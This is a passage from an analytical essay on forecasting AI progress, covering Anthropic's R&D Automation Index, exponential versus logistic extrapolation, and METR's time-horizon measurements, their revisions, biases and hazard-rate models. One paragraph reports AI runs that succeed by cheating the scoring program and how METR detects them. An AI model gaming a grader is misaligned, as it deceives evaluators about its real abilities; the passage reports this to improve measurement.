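The formula assumes the pace was already rising during those T years and will keep rising at the same rate. The table applies it to both ends of Hanson's original estimate, with T = 20.

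| How the pace changes | Years left if 5% done | Years left if 10% done |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 |

At a constant pace, estimating that 5% of the work is done rather than 10% adds 200 years to the forecast. If the pace doubles each decade, it adds only about ten. The fraction already done therefore matters little if progress is accelerating, and the rate of acceleration matters more. The researchers gave very little information about that rate, because both surveys recorded only whether progress had sped up, not by how much.

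Even "no noticeable acceleration" doesn't rule out the shorter times. If the pace doubles every 20 years and the field has covered 5% in the last 20, it covered 2.1% in the first decade and 2.9% in the second. Few people could reliably notice that difference when looking back over a career, but if the doubling continues, the remaining 95% will take 68 years, compared with 380 at a constant pace.

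A forecast that assumes a constant rate also depends on an assumption about computing power. Between 1992 and 2012 the price of computing fell by a factor of several hundred, so any progress in those years came with a huge increase in computing power. A forecaster who extends the same rate for 380 years is assuming 19 more periods like that one, which would multiply the computing power a dollar buys by more than 10⁴⁵. Physical limits would stop this growth long before the 380 years were up. If human-level AI needed that much computing power, it would never arrive, but evolution produced human brains with vastly less. More likely, equal shares of the distance take unequal amounts of time, and researchers who say 5% are describing the slow part.

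### What happened to the fields in Hanson's survey

Most of Hanson's answers are now more than ten years old, so we can compare them with what followed. If progress had continued at a constant rate, language processing would have gone from Cardie's 20% in 2013 to 33% in 2026, or from Kautz's 10% in 2016 to 15%. Analogical reasoning would have gone from 5% to 8.5%, and grasping from under 1% to under 1.6%.

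For language, these figures are far too low. In 2014 Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable but that deeper question answering still had far to go. AI systems now answer expert questions in ordinary language and follow long written instructions. CORE-Bench tests whether a system can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Reading papers and instructions is only part of that work, but it's hard to believe that a field only a third of the way to human level could produce systems that do it.

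Progress on analogy has also been much greater than 8.5% would suggest, at least on the puzzles that Mitchell's work made famous. These ask, for example, what ijk should become if abc becomes abd. By about 2023, language models could solve most of them. But the puzzles had been public for decades, so models may have seen many of them in training. Analogical reasoning also covers more than strings of letters.

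Progress in grasping is harder to assess. Robots have become better at it since 2014, especially in simulation, but the improvement is less obvious than in language, and a percentage means little unless people agree on what a robot hand must be able to pick up to count as human-level.

The researchers may still have judged the past correctly, and Cardie's 20% may have been a fair description of 1993 to 2013. The extrapolation failed because the next decade was very different, and it failed much more clearly in language than in grasping. A forecast that uses the median field as its threshold can't show such differences between fields.

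### A share that an AI company measures itself

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a more systematic estimate of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures, including the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

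At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, build and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, the latest month with an available figure, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

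Claude did most of the measuring. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026), a Romanian article based on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that one Claude agent picked out about 15,000 pieces of work from internal messages and documents, a second investigated how people and AI had done each piece, and a third rated AI's contribution. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate work that AI produced, and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

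The index has another weakness that better ratings wouldn't fix. It draws on current records, so the work it covers can change from month to month. If Claude makes one kind of experiment easier to run, researchers may run ten times as many, and Claude's share of the work will rise even though it hasn't learned to do anything new. A fixed list of tasks would avoid this. Epoch AI has listed over sixty research tasks, rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, and suggests extrapolating the fraction automated. Epoch AI wants such a list because it thinks the trends forecasters usually extend rely too heavily on things that are easy to measure.

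Outsiders can't check much of this yet. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Evaluators at METR later got unusually good access to Anthropic, but their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

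### Why the share can't keep growing exponentially

If the index figures are right and we take February's value as 1%, the share grew 26-fold in six months, doubling about every five and a half weeks. Getting from 26% to 100% takes log₂(100/26), or about 1.9, more doublings. If the exponential growth continued, Claude would lead all of Anthropic's research about two and a half months after August, around the end of October 2026. A month later, the same curve would be well above 100%, which is impossible.

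A logistic curve avoids this. If f is the share, the curve is

f/(1 − f) = c × e^(kt),

so the quantity that grows exponentially is the ratio of the work Claude leads to the work it doesn't. This ratio has no upper limit, although f does. It was 1/99 in February and 26/74 in August, which gives k = 0.59 per month. On this curve Claude leads 90% of the work about five and a half months after August, and 99% after about nine and a half.

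The next table adds a second logistic curve, which levels off at 50%, as it might if half of the work were of a kind that Claude couldn't lead.

| Month | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| May 2026 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| September 2026 | 45% | 39% | 34% |
| October 2026 | 77% | 53% | 40% |
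| November 2026 | 133% | 67% | 44% |
| February 2027 | 676% | 92% | 49% |

All three curves pass exactly through both published figures. Even a measurement from May would barely have helped to choose between them, because the curves are less than two points apart that month and the ratings are surely less precise than that. Yet on one curve Claude leads all of the research by late 2026, on another it leads nearly all of it in 2027, and on the third it never leads more than half.

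The starting figure is uncertain too. Vlădescu gives about 1% for March, not February. If the curves start from that figure, the exponential reaches 100% about two months after August, and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 90% after four and a half months and 99% after eight. A true February value of 0.5% would have almost the same effect. Both effects are small compared with that of the ceiling.

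METR's assessment for October is some evidence against the exponential curve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers remained in control, and that much of the acceleration, to about 1.9 times the earlier pace, came from researchers using AI as a research assistant. That doesn't sound like a company where AI leads nearly everything, although METR didn't use the index, so the comparison is inexact.

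If the fraction done, f, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its proportional monthly growth rate is k × (1 − f), where k is the rate when f is close to zero. Growth is almost all of k when f is 1%, about three quarters of it at 26%, and a tenth of it at 90%. Early data are therefore the worst guide to when growth will slow, because 1 − f has hardly changed. Many real shares probably follow something like an S-shape, because a few subtasks are very easy, a few are very hard, and most lie in between. If the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises steadily, the fraction done rises slowly, then quickly, and then slowly again.

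Another of Anthropic's measures, the share of its code that Claude writes, is already near its ceiling. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the 80% figure in June 2026, and Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the share was above 90% in September, so it can't double again. But the volume of code contributed per engineer each day, which has no ceiling, was more than 45 times the 2024 average in the third quarter. Judged by the share alone, progress would appear almost to stop even while the volume was growing rapidly, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

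A share of 100% on Anthropic's index also doesn't mean that AI can build its successor alone, because people still supervise at AL4. AL5 would mean this, but the share there is zero, and neither an exponential nor a logistic curve can start from zero.

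## How is the length of task that AI can complete measured, and how fast is it growing?

The length of task that AI can complete has no ceiling, unlike the share of work that it does. METR has tracked this length since 2025 as the time horizon, usually at a success rate of 50%. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has described METR's tasks as the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

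A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours, which serves as a measure of their difficulty. People often misread it as the time an AI system can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

METR's researchers begin by choosing tasks. In the original study, published in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them from three collections:

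| Collection | Tasks | What they involve | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | Single steps in a software developer's work | Seconds |
| HCAST | 97 | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity | A minute to about 30 hours |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Machine learning research engineering | About 8 hours |

Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. It must also be one coherent piece of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

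METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling about 2,500 hours of work.

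METR's staff then connect an AI model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. They adjust the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each test task. This gives a success rate for every task, and they fit a logistic curve to those rates:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human needs. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The larger β is, the more steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

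Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a human 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. Four hours is 15 minutes doubled four times, and the odds have fallen by a factor of 16, so they halve with each doubling (β is 0.69). They are therefore 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and even at 60 minutes, and the model's time horizon is one hour. The same curve gives its success rate at any other length:

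| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

In its summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the best models of early 2025 had success rates of almost 100% on tasks under four minutes and below 10% on tasks over about four hours.

The curve describes an average over tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

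METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, which is 15 minutes in the example. This figure depends partly on how the model does on hard tasks, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and METR acknowledges that this can lower the 80% horizon even if the model hasn't got worse at any task. One reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. METR doesn't give a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so, but nobody has measured this.

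### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to find the growth rate. METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + s × (release date in years).

The slope s is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 12/s months. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025, meaning the horizon more than tripled each year. The best model in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour.

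Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend and concluded that within five years AI could do many software tasks that take people a month, if their results carried over to real work. A working month is 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach that length in about 52 months, in mid-2029. But they also noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024. If each doubling took four months instead, AI would reach that length in August 2027. Most later work on the measure bears on which of these rates is right.

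### How the estimates have changed

In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | Released | Original estimate (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | 95% interval, new estimate |
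|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Old models mostly went down and new ones went up, so the line became steeper. The doubling times, in days, were as follows:

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
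|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time since 2019 barely differs between the two versions, partly because METR couldn't re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old values. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised version measures a slightly different quantity. The new figure of 131 days is within the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this margin shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

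The next change was a correction. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that statisticians add to a fit to stop it from producing extreme values. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, went from 14.5 hours to about 12. (The values in the table above predate the correction.)

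It makes sense that the estimates for the newest models changed most. An older model fails many of the tasks, so METR has plenty of results on both sides of its 50% point. A new model completes nearly all of them, so its 50% point depends on how steeply the fitted curve falls where there is little data, and a small change in the fitting method can move that point a long way.

METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 already had a wide margin of error, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, responded to the excitement over the result by writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. From then on, METR could tell that a new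 model exceeded the range of its test, but not by how much.

METR needed harder tasks and added them in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier set, and some are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models still did worse than people on tasks that needed judgement, but on the other tasks, the length they could complete kept growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

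Press accounts compare this doubling time of 3.6 months with four months on the old chart, which was the figure for models since 2023. At about 110 days, it falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. It confirms that growth has been faster than the seven-month doubling Kwa and colleagues first measured, but it isn't a sign that growth sped up again during 2026. If the current horizon is a working week, a month-long horizon is about two doublings away.

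### Why the level is uncertain

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 had just 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only five of them had measured human times, one fewer than in the original set, and the other 26 relied on estimates. Timing several professionals on a 20-hour task is expensive, and many of them will give up or fail. But relying on estimates means that the horizons of the strongest models depended mostly on someone's judgement of how long a task should take.

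Some AI runs also succeed only because the model cheats, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and then several people review the suspicious ones and correct the scores. Missed cheating affects the results most on long tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose all 31 long tasks took a human 16 hours and a model's odds of success halved with each doubling of length, as in the earlier example. If the model completed 13 of the tasks, its horizon would be 11.6 hours, but three more successes from undetected cheating would make it appear to be 17 hours.

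The software around the model, called the scaffold, also affects the estimate. When METR moved to a new system for running its tests, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this was due to chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old system, probably because they were sensitive to details of the scaffold.

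The biggest question about the level of the time horizon is whose working hours it represents. METR's human testers, or baseliners, have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task with no background on it, whereas most professionals work on projects they already know. METR therefore thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing the same task on the job, and suggests comparing them with the time a new employee or freelancer would need. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports estimates that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. At that extreme, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to four hours of a specialist's work.

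Another bias works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful attempts and leaves out people who worked for a long time and failed. If those people had continued until they succeeded, their times would presumably have raised the average. The tasks would then be rated as longer, and the models that complete them would have longer horizons.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, estimated the size of several of these errors. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but the reanalysis treats it as uncertain, especially where few people attempted the task or none succeeded, and includes that uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and the doubling time.

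| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in human times | Margins of error 14% wider |
| Take account of failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |
| Shift all human times by the typical spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |

The last row concerns differences in how fast people work. These differences are large, but they mostly cancel out if METR's baseliners are a fair sample. They don't cancel out if the baseliners as a group are faster or slower than the professionals METR wants to represent. If the group differed from those professionals by as much as one person usually differs from another, a 12-hour horizon would become 28 hours or five hours.

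Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote nearly all of the code and the post is very recent, so the result needs independent checking, which the published code makes possible. But there is a simple mathematical reason to expect it.

### Why a growth rate can be firmer than a level

Suppose every human time in METR's data is too short by the same factor, c. Correcting the error multiplies every task length by c, and therefore every horizon too. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses for its trend,

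log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h.

Multiplying every task length by a constant c moves every point up by log₂ c and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. An error of this kind could make an estimate of what AI can do today badly wrong without affecting the estimate of how fast it is improving.

The effect on a forecast date is also limited. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it moves the date by about five months. If specialists were ten times faster than METR's baseliners, the top of the range that Naam reports, the difference would be 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. These shifts would be larger if growth slowed. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, a tenfold difference would move the date by nearly two years.

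METR later found similar exponential growth in areas other than software, although the horizons themselves were very different. The trend also doesn't seem to depend on the logistic curve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* points out that many other curves linking success to task length also produce exponential growth in the horizon.

This protection disappears when the error depends on task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, though the public data don't show whether it did. Suppose the people who did one-minute tasks were typical professionals, those who did 16-hour tasks were twice as fast, and the difference grew steadily in between. METR would then record the 16-hour tasks as eight-hour tasks. Going from one minute to 16 hours takes 9.9 doublings, but METR would count only 8.9, so a true doubling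 time of 3.6 months would look like four months.

That error is modest because only one doubling out of ten is missing. It would be larger over a shorter range. If the missing doubling fell entirely between one hour and 16 hours, METR would count three doublings there instead of four, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would look like 4.8 months. Forecasters who use only recent models, because they think the recent rate is the relevant one, are therefore more exposed to this error than those who use the full record since 2019.

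Time Horizon 1.1 is a real example of an uneven change. Its new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Most of the new values were within the old margins of error, but because they moved in opposite directions at the two ends of the trend line, the doubling time since 2023 changed by a fifth. That is twice the largest change in any version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, which varied only the human times and not the choice of tasks.

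The choice of years affects the estimated growth rate more than either of these. In Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 197 days if the trend starts in 2019 (using the original values for the three earliest models) and 89 days if it starts in 2024. A forecaster can claim to know the growth rate to within 10% only after choosing which of these periods to extend.

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by estimating how difficulty for AI varies with human time across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The assumption holds fairly well over most of the range, but difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are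 tenfold increases.

The leading models crossed that easy stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May, had a horizon of about six minutes, and o1, released in December, had one of 40 minutes. This is a doubling every two and a half months, though some of the growth probably reflects the scale more than the models. A trend line that starts in 2024 includes this jump.

The jump can't explain all of the faster growth, because the horizon kept rising quickly afterwards. It went from 40 minutes for o1 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, 14 months later. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, on a part of the scale where Fithian finds no such distortion. But this estimate depends heavily on the last value. METR's margin for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time over those 14 months could be anywhere from 4.8 months down to 2.1.

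## Why might the length of task grow exponentially?

We have more reason to trust a trend when we can explain what produces it, because the explanation also indicates what would make it stop. METR's chart doesn't include such an explanation. Sourbut (2026) writes in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* that the only obvious lesson from the chart is that the line goes up.

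Two simple models are attempts at a better explanation, and both treat a long task as a collection of subtasks. In the first, each subtask adds another chance of failure, while in the second, success depends only on the hardest subtask.

### Every subtask is a chance to fail

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an AI system has the same small chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so an AI system would have a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it gets through the first hour of a two-hour task half the time and through the second hour in half of those cases, so it succeeds 25% of the time. In general, if h is the 50% horizon, the chance of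 completing a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/h).

This explains why a system that can complete a day's work half the time can complete two days' work in a row only a quarter of the time.

The model also shows why fewer errors mean a longer horizon. Suppose a task has n steps and the system fails at each with probability ε. It succeeds at all of them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives

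n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε,

because ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε when ε is small. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this result to explain how progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long tasks:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
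| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.875% | 554 |

The last improvement adds an eighth of a percentage point to the accuracy of a single step but doubles the length of task the system can do.

If h is the 50% horizon, setting 2^(−t/h) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h. The 99% horizon is 0.0145h, about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Since these are fixed fractions of h, they should all grow at the same rate, and Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons (212 and 213 days). The 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon. A system that succeeds at a task half the time would therefore be followed by one that succeeds 99% of the time about three and a half years later at seven months per doubling, or about two years later at four months per doubling.

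### Only the hardest subtask matters

Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a model in which a task is as hard as its hardest subtask. Longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain a very hard part. His derivation has four steps:

1. Give each task a set of random numbers, with twice as many for a task that is twice as long. Each number is the difficulty of one subtask, and the highest is the difficulty of the whole task.
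2. Give the AI system its own set of random numbers from the same distribution. A better system gets more of them, and the highest is its ability on that attempt.
3. The system succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest number.
4. Every number has the same chance of being the highest overall, so the system's chance of success is its share of all the numbers.

Suppose a task of length h has as many numbers as the system does, so that the system succeeds half the time. A task of length t has t/h times as many, which gives

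success = 1/(1 + t/h).

For 80% success, t must be h/4, and for 99% it must be h/99. This model is METR's logistic curve with its steepness fixed so that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. Hilton took the idea from research on the board game Hex, where a program with twice as much computing power as its opponent wins about two thirds of the games. The model predicts the same win rate for a player who draws twice as many numbers as the opponent.

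For a system with a one-hour horizon, the two models agree closely about short tasks and disagree about long ones:

| Human time | Constant hazard | Hardest subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 6% |

Hilton acknowledges that the constant hazard model doesn't allow for a system that recovers from small errors, and that his own model doesn't allow for one that fails at an easy subtask after completing a harder one.

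### How well the models fit

Hilton's model can be tested by letting the steepness vary. If

success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

then b should be 1. Hilton fitted this curve to METR's original data on 14 AI models and found values from 0.71 to 1.13, most of them a little below 1. He thinks errors in the human times could explain the shortfall, since they would flatten the curve. Ord drew constant-hazard curves through the results for six AI models and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, but he didn't run a formal comparison.

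Claude Opus 4.5 fits neither the constant hazard model nor the hardest-subtask model. On its original tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The constant hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and the hardest-subtask model predicts 72 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) gives a formula for converting the ratio into a steepness b, ratio = 4^(−1/b), which gives b = 0.58. But the ratio may be low only because Opus 4.5 succeeded on very hard tasks, which flattens METR's fitted curve.

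The curve for METR's human testers is just as flat, with b at 0.56. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. The hardest-subtask model predicts 11% at 12 hours, and the constant hazard model predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but his rule squares the success rate each time the length doubles, and he seems to have halved it instead.) People may be better than AI at fixing earlier mistakes, as Ord suggests, but the data also combine people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve too.

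### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is the constant hazard model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. Newer AI models had longer horizons but nearly the same k. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because that would explain its short 80% horizon, and he says he is puzzled that it didn't.

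A flat curve can also appear when the risk is constant within every task, if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half 30 minutes. Averaged over both kinds, the 50% horizon is 97 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.21, well below the 0.32 for each kind separately. Systems fail most of the risky tasks early on, so nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the safer kind.

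Zhao proves that this problem is general. Any curve of the kind METR uses can be an average of constant-hazard curves if b is 1 or less. Hilton's curve is one example. If the hazard rate λ varies from task to task with probability density h × e^(−hλ), the average success rate is

∫ e^(−λt) × h × e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h).

So Hilton's curve could describe the average even if Ord's original model held for every individual task. No amount of data on how success falls with length could distinguish between the two explanations.

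Running each task twice can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that both runs succeed is (2^(−t/h))², which equals the chance of one success on a task twice as long. The horizon for succeeding twice should then be exactly half the horizon for succeeding once, even when tasks differ in risk. If the risk fell during a task, the two-run horizon would be less than half, and if the risk rose, it would be more than half.

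Zhao applied this test to METR's records. For the strongest AI models, he estimated that the two-run horizon was typically about 76% of the ordinary one on METR's original tasks and 70% on the revised set. No AI model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. The evidence for a rising risk is weaker than those percentages suggest, because it disappears for the strongest models on the revised set when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes, among other things, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, which the data can't confirm.

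These results could also arise without a rising risk, if many failures come from subtasks the system can't do at all. Zhao cites a finding that repeated runs of an AI model on the same METR task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. This fits the explanation, because trying again won't help with a subtask the system can't do. Sourbut interprets the hazard rate as the share of subtasks in a field that are still beyond the system. Longer tasks include more subtasks, so they are more likely to include an impossible one. The success rate would still fall exponentially with length, but chance would have little effect on whether the system succeeded at a given task.

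This uncertainty matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. The next table shows four curves extended to a 99% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5. The first two use only METR's 50% horizon, and the other two pass through both the 50% and 80% horizons.

| Curve | 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4 minutes |
| Hardest subtask | 3 minutes |
| METR's curve, b = 0.58 | 7 seconds |
| Hamilton's curve, k = 0.48 | 2.5 seconds |

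Ord reports an even larger gap, a factor of 20, between the 99% horizons given by Hamilton's kind of curve and by METR's. He concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". Forecasts of when people could leave an AI system to work unchecked are deeply uncertain too.

### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the risk of failure directly by lengthening a simple task. They gave AI models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions contained the whole plan and all the necessary knowledge, so a model could fail only by making a mistake in carrying out the plan.

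All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the hazard rate was rising.

To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of the model's earlier answers. When they filled it with correct answers, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, at least for the smaller models, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. When they put in more wrong answers, accuracy fell further. Larger models were less affected by long inputs but were still more likely to make mistakes when the record contained their own earlier mistakes.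 This may be because they are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of errors that may be another error.

Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in every 9,800 steps. Adding up numbers is much simpler than debugging software, though, so these results can't be converted into time horizons.

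The test also gives no credit for noticing a mistake and fixing it, which is a large part of how people finish long projects. If a system makes an error at a fraction ε of its steps and repairs a fraction r of its errors in time, the formula becomes

n ≈ 0.69/(ε × (1 − r)).

A system that errs on 1% of its steps has a horizon of 69 steps if it repairs none of its errors, about 690 if it repairs 90% of them, and about 1,390 if it repairs 95%. Its horizon can therefore double even if it makes mistakes just as often. There is little evidence that AI systems are improving in this way. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models without built-in reasoning to check their own answers only partly solved the problem of errors leading to more errors.

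### Why the error rate keeps falling

Neither model explains why the horizon should grow exponentially over time, because each only restates the trend in different terms. In Ord's model, a horizon that doubles every seven months means a hazard rate that halves every seven months. In Hilton's, it means that AI systems get twice as many random numbers every seven months.

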